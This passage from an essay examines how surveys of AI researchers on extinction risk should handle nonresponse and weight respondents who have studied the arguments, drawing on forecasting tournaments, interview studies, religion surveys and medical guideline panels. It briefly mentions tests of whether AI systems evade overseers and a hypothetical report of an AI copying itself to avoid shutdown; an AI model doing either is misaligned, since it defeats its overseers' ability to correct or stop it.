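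Inviting more people wouldn't narrow the range. If AI Impacts wrote to 40,000 researchers and 10% replied, the range would still be 90 points wide. Doubling the response rate to 20% would only reduce it to 80 points. It would be much better to choose a small random sample of nonrespondents and try hard to reach nearly all of them. The statisticians Morris Hansen and William Hurwitz proposed this for postal surveys in *The Problem of Non-Response in Sample Surveys* (1946), with interviewers visiting some of the people who hadn't returned the questionnaire.

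For the follow-up, the survey team could ask AI researchers a few questions by phone or at a conference and offer a larger payment than in the original survey. Suppose the team picks 500 nonrespondents at random, and 350 answer while 150 still don't reply. Of the 350, 105 give at least a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment, 140 give a lower chance, and 105 say they have never considered the question.

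Combined with the original survey, these invented results would put worried researchers at between 24% and 51% of everyone invited, give or take a few points of sampling error. The range would be 27 points wide instead of 90, after only 500 extra contacts. At least 19% of everyone invited would never have considered the question. More reminders could reduce the number of people who hadn't replied, but they couldn't show whether that 19% agreed or disagreed, because those researchers would have no opinion to report.

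## Does giving more weight to those who studied the question correct the count or rig it?

Even if every invited researcher replied to a survey, someone would still have to decide how much each answer should count. An engagement weight makes an answer count for more if the respondent has engaged more with the arguments. If someone who has read the literature gets a weight of 3, their answer counts as three answers. Counting only considered opinions means giving all other opinions a weight of 0.

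Supporters of weighting can argue that study improves people's judgment. Opponents can argue that people tend to study AI risk because they already find it plausible, so the extra weight would go mostly to people who are worried.

### Why study should count

Studying the arguments for AI risk can correct mistakes on both sides. A sceptic may learn that the arguments don't depend on machines being conscious, and a worried researcher may come across Thorstad's objections to instrumental convergence. Someone can therefore favour giving more weight to researchers who have studied the question without expecting this to raise the count of those who are worried.

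People defer to specialists on most technical questions. A patient with a heart murmur asks a cardiologist rather than a random sample of doctors. People who cite Doran and Zimmerman's climate survey usually quote the figure for the most specialised climatologists instead of the lower one for all respondents. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* similarly argues that the relevant experts on the existence of God are philosophers of religion, not philosophers in general.

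Leaving a count unweighted is also a choice about how much each opinion should matter. It gives an improvised answer the same weight as a considered one, and it gives zero weight to everyone outside the survey, including philosophers and computer security experts who may know a good deal about the question.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) that people develop reliable intuitions only where the world is regular enough to learn from and they get feedback on their judgments. Cardiologists find out whether their patients recover, but nobody gets feedback on a forecast of human extinction. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, says experts often fall back on their best guesses because there is little empirical evidence about catastrophic risks from AI, though he allows that these guesses may be the best evidence available.

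A good record on other forecasts wouldn't help much in deciding whose opinion deserves more weight. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability of an event and another who is just as good but never answers below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart with a standard scoring rule would take about a hundred million forecasts. A specialist who greatly overestimates the probability of very unlikely disasters could therefore have an excellent record.

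AI safety researchers get feedback on narrower questions, such as whether a system tries to evade its overseers in a test, so their opinions deserve more weight on those questions than on the overall probability of extinction.

### Who chooses to study AI risk

Narayanan and Kapoor think selection inflates estimates of the risk. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and their colleagues reinforce the belief. Someone who thinks a technology is that powerful can reasonably think it might also do terrible harm. They add that in the AI safety community, naming a high probability of doom seems to have become a way to show commitment to the cause. They also suspect that worry about AI draws people into forecasting, because many forecasters belong to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in existential risk.

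Selection matters less if studying the evidence changes people's minds. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it does, because so little evidence bears on the question. They quote Karger and colleagues, who ran a forecasting tournament and reported that few participants changed their minds, even though they were offered money to persuade others. If people keep the opinions they started with, a count of specialists mostly reflects who chose to study the question.

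Some people also study the arguments, reject them and go back to other work. Suppose 200 researchers spend a month on the arguments and half of them end up convinced. Sixty of the convinced take jobs in AI safety, but only five of the unconvinced do, since few people want to spend a career on a problem they think isn't real. A survey of AI safety researchers would then find 92% of them worried, although the arguments had persuaded only half of those who studied them. A survey could avoid this particular error by asking people what they have read instead of where they work, because it would then count the 95 sceptics who went back to robotics or computer vision.

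Narayanan and Kapoor mention in a footnote that forecasters may also have reasons to *underestimate* the risk. They find those reasons less persuasive and leave them out, because they think people who want governments to restrict freedom carry the burden of proof. That may be a fair rule for policy, but it doesn't help show how far a count is off or in which direction.

Whoever sets the weights must also decide what counts as having studied the question. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) compares scepticism about AI risk to other kinds of scientific scepticism and suggests ways to reduce it among AI researchers. If Yampolskiy is right about the risk, this is as reasonable as trying to reduce scepticism about climate change. But someone who sees disagreement as a problem to fix may choose a reading list that sceptics find one-sided, and may suspect that anyone who finishes it unconvinced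 hasn't understood it. If those unconvinced readers get a weight of 0, everyone counted as informed will be worried about AI risk.

### Sceptics, builders and incentives

Many people have studied AI risk and remain sceptical, including Thorstad, Narayanan and Kapoor. The AI experts in the forecasting tournament spent months trying to persuade each other, but a quarter of them still put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.25% or less, and another quarter put it at 12% or more. Giving this group extra weight wouldn't produce a consensus.

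Some informed people are sceptical of AI risk, but that doesn't show that doubters are as likely to study it as worried people are. The selection argument therefore still holds, though it can't justify ignoring specialists altogether.

An unweighted count of AI researchers also has a selection problem, because people who build AI systems chose their work too. Anyone who thought in 2015 that AI would probably kill everyone had an obvious reason not to help build it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect selection to fill the field with people who think AI is powerful, but it may also fill it with people who think AI is good. These effects push estimates of extinction risk in opposite directions, and nobody can say which is larger without measuring them.

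Incentives are just as hard to add up. If a safety researcher's salary comes from donors who worry about extinction, she could lose her job by concluding that the risk is negligible. An engineer with shares in an AI company could lose a lot of money if governments took the risk seriously. The company might also profit from talk of danger, since it makes the product sound powerful. Because people on either side can easily be accused of bias, the accusation is weak evidence against both.

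### Three histories behind one survey

Suppose a survey of 1,000 researchers produces these results.

| | Worried | Not worried | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studied the arguments | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Didn't study them | 100 | 760 | 860 |
| All | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Among those who studied the arguments, 71% are worried, compared with 12% of the others and 20% overall. This gap is much wider than in the real surveys, where engagement and worry are only weakly linked. The table alone doesn't show whether studying AI risk alarms people, because at least three quite different histories could have produced it.

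**Selection.** At the start, 200 researchers were inclined to worry. Half of them studied the arguments, compared with 5% of the other 800, and nobody changed their mind. So 100 worried and 40 unworried researchers studied the arguments.

**Persuasion.** Only 116 people were worried at the start. Of the 140 chosen at random to study the arguments, 16 were already worried. Studying the arguments persuaded 84 of the other 124, so 100 of the 140 ended up worried.

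**Reassurance.** At the start, 240 people were worried, and all 140 who studied the arguments came from this group. Studying reassured 40 of them and left 100 worried. Study makes people less worried in this scenario, but those who studied are still about six times as likely to be worried as the rest.

If all 1,000 researchers studied the arguments and reacted as their colleagues had, the result would differ greatly from one history to another. The figure below for the reassurance history assumes that people who began as doubters would remain doubters.

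| History | Worried at first | Effect of study | Worried if everyone studied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 200 | None | 200 |
| Persuasion | 116 | Persuades about two thirds of doubters | About 715 |
| Reassurance | 240 | Reassures two in seven of the worried | About 171 |

Of the 140 researchers who studied the question, 71% are worried. If the persuasion history is true, that is a good estimate of what the whole profession would think after studying it. If the selection history is true, that figure is more than three times too high, and the plain count of 20% is correct.

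The general problem is easy to write down. Let *a* be the share of the studied group who were worried beforehand. Let *r* be the share of those worried people whom study reassured, and *g* the share of doubters whom it persuaded. The share of the group who are worried afterwards is then

*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)*g*.

The survey shows only that this equals 100/140, or 5/7. With one equation and three unknowns, many combinations fit. A larger sample would estimate the fraction more precisely but still leave the three unknowns undetermined.

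Even with selection, the worried researchers' opinions have some value. If 200 people found the arguments plausible when they first heard an outline, that is some evidence that the arguments are plausible. But in the selection history, study added nothing to those first impressions, so giving extra weight to the people who studied would count some first impressions several times.

The survey could ask the 140 what they thought before they began reading. Their answers would help, although people often misremember their old opinions as closer to their present ones. Studies that follow people over time avoid this problem.

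### Philosophers of religion and God

Philosophers face a similar choice when they count opinions about God. In PhilPapers' *Survey Results* for 2020, 18.9% of 1,770 philosophers accepted or leaned towards theism, and 67.0% accepted or leaned towards atheism. Philosophers of religion answer very differently. *Religious beliefs and philosophical views* (De Cruz 2018) lists the results of four surveys: the 2009 PhilPapers survey, one De Cruz ran with Johan De Smedt, an earlier one of her own, and her latest.

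| Survey | Theists among philosophers of religion | Theists among other philosophers | Philosophers of religion in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhilPapers, 2009 | 72.3% | 11.6% | 47 |
| De Cruz and De Smedt, 2016 | 73.1% | 23.9% | 271 |
| De Cruz, 2017 | 60.5% | 15% | 119 |
| De Cruz, 2018 | 61.1% | Not surveyed | 139 |

In the 2009 survey, theists made up about 15% of all respondents but 72% of the specialists. Counting only the specialists would change a large atheist majority into a large theist one.

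An archived page from PhilPapers gives three possible reasons why specialists differ from other philosophers. Their judgments may be better grounded, people with certain views may be more likely to enter the speciality, or a literature written by insiders may have corrupted the specialists' judgment. The page also reports that specialists in decision theory are more inclined to take both boxes in Newcomb's Problem, and that specialists in the philosophy of mathematics are more inclined to think that numbers exist independently of us.

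Many philosophers who would defer to decision theorists about Newcomb's Problem wouldn't defer to philosophers of religion about God. They may be right to treat the two groups differently, because few people grow up with strong feelings about Newcomb's Problem. But they rely on background knowledge about who enters each field, since a gap in opinion between specialists and everyone else looks the same whatever caused it.

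De Cruz recruited philosophers of religion through a mailing list and blogs, and analysed 139 questionnaires. When she asked why they had specialised in the subject, 43.9% mentioned a religious upbringing, identity or experience. About a third mentioned philosophical interest, and 7.2% wanted to defend or spread their religion. Respondents could give more than one reason.

She also asked whether their beliefs had changed. Seventeen had gone from religious belief to non-belief, often as undergraduates who had just encountered the objections to theism, and 13 had gone the other way. By the end, the sample contained 85 theists and 33 atheists or agnostics. Eleven of the theists had once been atheists or agnostics, and 12 of the atheists and agnostics had once been believers. So 86 of these 118 people had started as believers, and 85 ended as theists.

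Changes of mind therefore explain almost none of the theist majority in this sample. Most of the theists had believed before they took up the subject, or at least reported no conversion to belief. This looks a lot like the selection history, except that some people changed their minds and the changes nearly cancelled out.

Of the 86 respondents who started as believers, 12 (14%) lost their belief, while 11 of the 32 who started as non-believers (34%) became theists. Grouping people by their final position can misleadingly suggest that philosophy weakens faith, since more than a third of the atheists and agnostics were former believers but only 13% of the theists were former non-believers. Rasmussen (2022), in *Does Studying Philosophy Make You an Atheist?*, points out that the comparison has to account for the number of theists among the respondents.

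Even those percentages don't show that the arguments favour theism. An atheist who comes to find the arguments for God convincing has a new reason to specialise in them, while one who finds them weak will probably work on something else and never see De Cruz's invitation. Asking specialists how they came to their views is better than asking only what they think now, but it still leaves out the people who chose other subjects.

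Philosophers may also rarely change their minds. Bourget and Chalmers (2023), in *Philosophers on Philosophy*, compared the answers of people who took the PhilPapers survey in both 2009 and 2020. Support for most positions moved by less than two percentage points. These are net changes, so switches in opposite directions could have cancelled out, as the conversions De Cruz found nearly did.

De Cruz doesn't think self-selection alone should make a philosopher doubt her views. She uses the philosopher Katia Vavova's principle that learning where a belief came from should lower your confidence only if it gives you good independent reason to think you are mistaken. If a Christian took up the subject because of his upbringing, that doesn't give him reason to think Christians reason badly about it. De Cruz may be right about individuals, but self-selection still matters when counting specialists.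 If most of them believed in God before they began, the size of the majority is weak evidence of how study affects belief, even if each reasons perfectly well.

She is more troubled by how few positions the field considers. Philosophers of religion mostly debate Christian theism, a generic theism and atheism, and pay little attention to Buddhist, Mormon or polytheist ideas. Similarly, if most people who study AI risk first learned to picture a single system pursuing a single goal, they may overlook other ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and reasons why it might not.

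Selection should be less severe for AI risk than for religion, because few AI researchers grew up in families that taught them to fear AI, and new evidence about AI systems arrives every year. But De Cruz's figures show that a large majority of specialists can hold the same view across several surveys without having reached it through study.

### Panels that limit people with a stand

Medical organisations have to decide how much weight to give experts when they write recommendations, and the doctors who know most about a treatment have often built a career on it. Norris and colleagues (2012) compared guidelines on mammograms for women in their forties, and found that those with a radiologist among the authors were more likely to recommend routine screening. The comparison can't show whether this is because radiologists know more about mammograms than other doctors do or because they value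 them too highly.

In *Clinical Practice Guidelines We Can Trust* (2011), the US Institute of Medicine advised organisations to ask panel members about their intellectual interests as well as their financial ones. It said people with conflicts of interest should be at most a minority of a panel and should not chair it, but accepted that some panels can't do their work without such people.

The American College of Chest Physicians used a stricter rule for its 2012 guidelines on preventing and treating blood clots. Guyatt and colleagues explained it in *The Vexing Problem of Guidelines and Conflict of Interest* (2010). The College treated intellectual conflicts as seriously as financial ones, and anyone who had written a study that bore directly on a recommendation had a conflict. Specialists with important conflicts could discuss the evidence but couldn't help decide the recommendation. An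 expert in research methods with no important conflicts led each chapter.

This rule takes the final decision away from the people most likely to spot a technical mistake in it. It is also hard to enforce. Neumann and colleagues (2013) studied the same guidelines and found low compliance with the rule when panel members voted anonymously. Lisa Bero and Quinn Grundy object to the whole idea in *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* (2016), arguing that everyone has beliefs and experiences, and that treating these as conflicts could exclude useful people and distract attention from financial conflicts.

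From 1977 to 2013, the US National Institutes of Health held consensus conferences, at which specialists presented the evidence to a panel of outsiders who hadn't publicly taken a side. The panel then wrote a statement, usually within a few days.

In January 1997 one of these panels concluded that the evidence didn't justify recommending mammograms to all women in their forties, and that each woman should decide for herself. Many specialists were furious, the director of the National Cancer Institute publicly disagreed, and the Senate voted 98 to 0 for a resolution in favour of screening. Another expert body, the US Preventive Services Task Force, left the decision to individual women in 2009 but in 2024 recommended screening from the age of 40.

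A panel of outsiders lacks detailed knowledge, so specialists can dismiss its verdict. Whoever chooses the speakers also has a lot of influence, because the panel has only a few days to learn the subject. But its members are less likely to be defending their own earlier work.

Both medical approaches let specialists explain the evidence without giving them all the votes, which an engagement weight can't do. An organiser could try the same with AI by choosing twelve machine learning researchers who have never taken a public stand on extinction and having Carlsmith and Thorstad argue in front of them. After years of public debate, researchers without a stand may be unusually cautious or uninterested, so the panel wouldn't represent the profession. Twelve matching verdicts also wouldn't count as twelve separate opinions, because people who learn a subject from the same few speakers or texts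 don't form their views independently.

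## Do people change their minds when they engage with the arguments?

A few studies have followed people as they engaged with the arguments, some through an hour of conversation and others through months of debate. They can help show whether studying the arguments persuades people or mostly attracts those who are already worried. Only Field's reading experiment had a control group, and in it a few minutes spent reading a warning did little to change people's views.

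### An hour with an interviewer

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, spoke to 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to *Interviews*, the project's website, Gates picked 92 of them at random from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021 and added five whom others had recommended. The invitation offered payment for talking about AI and its future and didn't mention AI safety. Few people replied, which Gates says biased the sample towards friendly people.

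Gates explained the arguments as well as asking about them. Gates asked interviewees to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone or running out of money, and pointed out that nobody yet knows how to turn such instructions into mathematics that a machine can follow. Gates then asked whether it is valid to argue that highly intelligent systems won't do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous.

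Of the 95 people who responded, 55 called the argument valid at some point in the hour-long conversation and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both. Some may have changed their minds, and others may have accepted one half of the argument and rejected the other. One would also expect this from people working out an opinion for the first time. The counts are rough because one person did most of the coding and nobody checked all of it.

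The interviewees also split over instrumental convergence. Those who rejected it mostly said that designers would choose an objective that avoided the problem, or that people or other AI systems would monitor the system. LeCun gave Russell much the same answers.

Only 41% of the interviewees had heard of AI alignment. Fifty-five accepted the argument about designers' intentions, including 30 who had not heard of alignment. Those 30 were a little over half of the newcomers, compared with about three fifths of the people who knew the term. This is some of the best evidence on how people like Noor, the invented speech researcher who has never considered the question, respond when somebody explains one of the main arguments to them. But calling an argument valid in conversation commits a person to much less than giving a probability of extinction does, and the newcomers had heard the case only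 from Gates.

Gates's team contacted the interviewees again five or six months later. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* reports that 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. That is a lot for an hour's conversation. But a lasting effect need not mean more worry, since a researcher could have become more confident that the argument fails. Some may also have answered out of politeness to an interviewer they liked, and without a probability estimate from before the interview, nobody can check how much their views changed.

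When asked about doing alignment research themselves, 13 of the 55 people who answered were potentially interested. Gates tended not to ask people who had dismissed the arguments, so the share among all 97 interviewees was probably lower.

### A tournament with prizes for persuasion

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, Karger and colleagues found that superforecasters were far less worried about AI than specialists were. The Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. Participants forecast alone at first, then in teams within their own group, and then with the other group.

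According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the hope behind this design was that experts, who knew the subjects, and superforecasters, who knew how to forecast, would converge if they had months to talk and prizes for accuracy. The two groups did not converge on most risks. Hadshar reports that the final median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100, meaning one that kills at least a tenth of humanity, was 2.13% among superforecasters and 12% among experts on AI.

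Some participants later blamed the format. By the time the two groups met, everyone had been forecasting for months and many had lost interest. One participant doubted that comment threads suited such a complex subject, and another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed. Participants with strong fears about AI also overestimated how worried the others were, which is a reason to distrust anyone's impression of what "most experts" think.

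### Eight weeks on one disagreement

The Forecasting Research Institute then ran a smaller project with people who strongly disagreed about AI. Eleven sceptics and eleven worried participants spent eight weeks in April and May 2023 reading, forecasting, writing to each other and talking on video calls. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The worried participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in effective altruism. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* gives each group's median forecast.

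| | Sceptics | Worried |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first estimate | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, final estimate | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| At least one very bad outcome from AI in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |

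The worried group accounted for nearly all the change in percentage points. Odds are a fairer measure for such small probabilities, and by that measure the sceptics' estimate rose by a fifth and the worried group's fell by a quarter. The worried group's estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still 167 times as high at the end.

Even that change may have had little to do with the debate. Many participants didn't attribute their revisions to anything they had heard in the project. People chosen for their extreme answers also tend to give slightly less extreme ones when asked again, whatever happens in between.

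The two groups agreed that machines would probably match people at nearly all mental work this century. They disagreed about how long AI would then take to become far more capable than humans at everything, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

The two groups approached these questions from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants thought of the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived. The worried participants were also more willing to trust an argument with many steps, whereas the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour in real systems. This is the difference Steinhardt described between an engineering and a philosophical approach, and eight weeks of discussion did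 little to reduce it.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was METR, or a similar group that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reporting that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would become more worried if this happened, and the worried group would become less worried if it didn't. But the institute calculated that one of its top questions would, on average, close only about 5% of the gap. A small figure is not surprising, because someone who expects to change her mind in a particular direction has reason to change it now.

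### What the unmoved sceptics show

These sceptics put in a median of 80 hours and could summarise the other side's case well, but their median estimate of the risk rose by only 0.02 percentage points. If scepticism about AI risk came mainly from not knowing the arguments, we would expect a larger rise.

A commenter on the institute's post says that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one failed to persuade clever people whom the institute had picked for their record of accurate predictions. The commenter adds that superforecasters lose little by raising their estimate to 2%, while people who work on AI safety have a lot at stake, because if they are right, their work is some of the most important in history.

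The sceptics may have missed part of the worried group's view. Another commenter noticed that the worried group's own summary began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right. The sceptics' summary of the worried group's position left this out. Someone who believes instead that many things must go wrong before humanity dies out will naturally find extinction unlikely. So a sceptic could know each of the arguments and still not have seen the question as the worried group did.

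A second reply is that superforecasters don't know enough about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 tournament questions whose answers are now known, and reports that superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. On four AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of that happening by 2025, and the experts 8.6%.

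This is an embarrassing error for people whose main qualification is accuracy, and it concerns the speed of progress, one of the two sides' disagreements. But it doesn't show that the experts are right about extinction. The groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and forecasters who did well on them had similar views about long-term risks to those who did badly. On average, individuals in both groups did no better than a formula that predicted no change.

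The choice of participants weakens the evidence more than either of these replies does. The institute wanted people who strongly disagreed, and they are the least likely to change their minds. An AI researcher who has never thought about extinction, or who made up a 5% estimate while filling in a survey, might well react differently to 80 hours of reading.

The sceptics' firmness refutes the claim that anyone who understands the case for AI risk will accept it, but not the more modest claim that many AI researchers would worry more if they knew the arguments. The worried group's firmness is equally a problem for sceptics who attribute worry to misunderstanding, because that group spent weeks with well-informed critics and still ended at 20%.

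### An evening at Harvard

The audience at Harvard in March 2026 changed their views more in about an hour than the forecasters had in eight weeks. They heard a 13-minute talk by Nate Soares on why superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after.

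The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%, because 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Of the rest, 29 gave a higher answer the second time and six gave a lower one. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* breaks the changes down by how much people said they had already heard or read about the arguments.

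| Earlier familiarity | People | Went up | Came down | Average change, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

People who had thought least about AI risk changed their minds most readily, which fits the idea that unexamined opinions are weakly held. The figure for experts means only that two out of ten people lowered their estimates.

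Before the event, familiarity with AI risk had no clear connection with worry. Afterwards, the people who knew least about the subject tended to be the most worried. Someone who surveyed the audience only after the event could have concluded that learning about AI risk makes people calmer, when the pattern came from newcomers who had just heard an alarming talk.

Soares gave the talk and is one of the paper's two authors. The numbers may still be right, but the audience had listened to one advocate and may have felt some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. They filled in the second survey the same evening, so nobody knows whether they would still have answered 70% a month later.

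### Experts who could revise their answers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* could have provided before-and-after figures for a much larger group. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then revise their answers. The study began with 272 experts in September 2025, and 214 of them completed all three rounds by November.

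The published results give the panel's final answers but not how much individual members changed theirs. Even a count of revisions would be hard to interpret, because the later questionnaires came with each person's earlier answers filled in. Someone who left an answer unchanged may have considered the other experts' reasons and rejected them, or may have been in a hurry. The data are public, so it would at least be possible to calculate how many people revised their estimates and whether they moved towards the majority.

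### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun, publicly changed their minds about AI risk, and in 2023 both began to warn that AI could cause human extinction. Their histories suggest that new AI systems did more to change their minds than the arguments did, although people often cite them as proof that experts who take the arguments seriously come to accept them.

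Hinton had accepted an important part of the case years earlier. In *The Doomsday Invention*, a 2015 New Yorker article, Raffi Khatchadourian asked him whether people could control a superintelligent machine. Hinton answered that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. But he didn't expect such machines before 2070, and he continued his research.

When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he had once thought AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or even further off, but no longer thought so. The abilities of the latest language models had impressed him. He also had a new argument that thousands of copies of a digital system can each learn something different and share it immediately, which human brains can't do.

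Bengio also knew the arguments before they worried him much. He took part in the 2019 Facebook exchange in which Russell defended instrumental convergence against LeCun, and asked how LeCun would answer Russell's point. His public warnings came more than three years later, after the release of ChatGPT. In July 2023 he told a US Senate committee that he and others had once thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now believed it could arrive within a few years or decades. He has also written about how hard it is for researchers to accept that their own work might be dangerous, so he may have had reasons for not looking closely earlier.

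A researcher can become much more worried without changing her opinion of any argument about control. Suppose she thinks superhuman AI would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a 10% chance of arriving in the next thirty years. She would then put the risk over that period at 2%. If seeing a new system leads her to raise the chance of arrival to 80%, her estimate of the risk rises to 16%, even though she thinks superhuman AI would be no more dangerous than she did before.

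Still, the arguments matter in this example, because a chatbot's ability to explain a joke is a reason to fear extinction only if one already suspects that very capable systems would be hard to control. The sceptical forecasters had similarly said that demonstrations would change their minds where theory hadn't.

The cases of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio can't show how often experts change their minds about AI risk, because researchers who look into it and stay unconcerned rarely make the news. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, saw the same systems and heard the same arguments, and he remained sceptical.

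### A deliberative poll of AI researchers

The studies so far observed self-selected audiences, people chosen for their strong opinions, or researchers whose earlier views nobody recorded. Deliberative polling is a well-tested way to do better. The political scientist James Fishkin has run these polls since the 1990s to find out what the public would think if people had a good chance to consider a question.

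The organisers of a deliberative poll survey a random sample of people, then bring them together for a weekend. Participants get a briefing that advocates on every side have checked, discuss it in small mixed groups with a moderator, question competing experts, and then answer the original questionnaire again. In 2019, Fishkin and his colleagues brought together more than 500 American voters to discuss five divisive issues, while a control group answered the same questions without attending. The participants' opinions became less polarised than the control group's, and a year later the two groups still differed in how they voted.

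Mixing people with different views is important. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), by David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie, describes an experiment in which residents of liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discussed politics with people from their own city. Both groups became more extreme in their views. A reading group made up only of safety researchers, or only of engineers who find AI risk ridiculous, could easily have the same effect.

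For AI risk, the organisers could choose researchers at random from those who publish at the main conferences and offer them, say, $2,000 to attend a weekend event on a question about AI, without telling them which question. That is forty times what AI Impacts pays, so it should attract people with no interest in extinction. Everyone who accepted would first answer a questionnaire that included the option "I have never considered this". It would ask separately when advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it would be, so that the organisers could recognise changes like Hinton's.

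Half of the participants, chosen at random, would then spend the weekend on AI risk. Carlsmith and Thorstad could write the briefing together, each presenting his own case and checking the other's. The other half would get the same pay to discuss another topic, such as copyright. Everyone would answer the questionnaire again on Sunday evening and a year later. The control group is especially useful because AI changes so fast. If an alarming incident happened during that year, it would affect both groups, so the organisers could separate its effect from the weekend's.

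Suppose half of the control group put the chance of extinction at 10% or more. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points, the organisers would need about 400 people in each group, which would cost $1.6 million in payments alone. Adjusting for the answers people gave before the weekend would reduce the number needed, perhaps by half, because it would remove much of the variation between people that is unrelated to the discussion.

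| Result, compared with the control group | What it would suggest |
|---|---|
| More worried, and still so after a year | Study persuades ordinary researchers, so worried specialists didn't all start out worried |
| Less worried, and still so after a year | The case looks weaker on examination, and specialists are more worried because of who chooses to specialise |
| Hardly anyone moves | People mostly keep their first impressions, and a specialist's opinion reveals little more than a newcomer's |
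| Many people move, in both directions, and the average stays the same | The overall survey figure is about right, but one researcher's quick answer is a poor guide to what she would think after study |
| People move at first but are back where they started a year later | The atmosphere of the weekend probably had more influence than the arguments |

The organisers could also see how the people who had never considered the question divided once they had, which no ordinary survey can show.

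A lasting change would show that the arguments persuade AI researchers, but unsound arguments can persuade people too. To test whether a weekend of study brings researchers closer to the truth, the organisers could run the same exercise on old technological forecasts that have already come true or failed, without telling participants which did. If study didn't help participants tell the forecasts that came true from those that failed, there would be less reason to trust its effect on their opinions about extinction.

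## Which weights can be used, and what do they do to the number?

Nobody has yet run a deliberative poll of AI researchers, so anyone who wants a count to reflect how much respondents have studied the arguments has to weight ordinary survey answers.

The weighted share of researchers who hold a view is the sum of the weights of those who hold it, divided by the sum of everyone's weights. If researcher *i* has weight *wᵢ*, and *xᵢ* is 1 if she holds the view and 0 if she doesn't, the share is

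Σ *wᵢxᵢ* / Σ *wᵢ*.

In the invented group of 100, 15 researchers have studied the arguments, and 10 of them are worried. Another 65 have an unexamined opinion, and 25 of them are worried. The other 20 have no view. Suppose a studied opinion gets a weight of 3, an unexamined one gets 1 and a missing one gets 0. The worried researchers then have a total weight of 3 × 10 + 25 = 55, out of 3 × 15 + 65 = 110, or 50%. If studied and unexamined opinions count equally, the figure is 35 out of 80, or 44%.

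| Weight of a studied opinion | Worried | Total | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 80 | 44% |
| 2 | 45 | 95 | 47% |
| 3 | 55 | 110 | 50% |
| 5 | 75 | 140 | 54% |
| 10 | 125 | 215 | 58% |
| Only studied opinions count | 10 | 15 | 67% |

In this example, any weight above 3 produces a worried majority and any weight below 3 doesn't, so an analyst who had already seen the answers could choose the headline by picking a weight of 2 or 4.

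The weight of 0 also affects the share, because it removes the 20 researchers with no view from the total. If they are given a weight of 1 instead, the share falls from 50% to 42%.

Weighting also makes a sample less precise. Survey statisticians often estimate the loss with Leslie Kish's formula, which divides the square of the summed weights by the sum of the squared weights. With a weight of 3, the 80 opinions are about as informative as 60 equally weighted ones, and with a weight of 10, about as informative as 30.

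### What a weight of 3 assumes

In 1982 the economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush worked out the best weights for a group voting on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer. If people make their mistakes independently, and someone is right with probability *p*, her vote should have a weight proportional to log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Someone who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and someone who does worse than chance gets a negative weight, because her vote is evidence for the other answer.

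On this formula, a weight of 3 is about right if unexamined opinions are correct 55% of the time and studied ones 65% of the time. Nobody knows how often either group is right about extinction, but the formula turns a vague preference for informed people into a claim that others can dispute. A ten-point gain in accuracy from study is not outlandish. But if the people who studied the arguments all learned them from the same few essays, they will share some mistakes, and the formula will give them too much weight.

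### Keeping only the engaged

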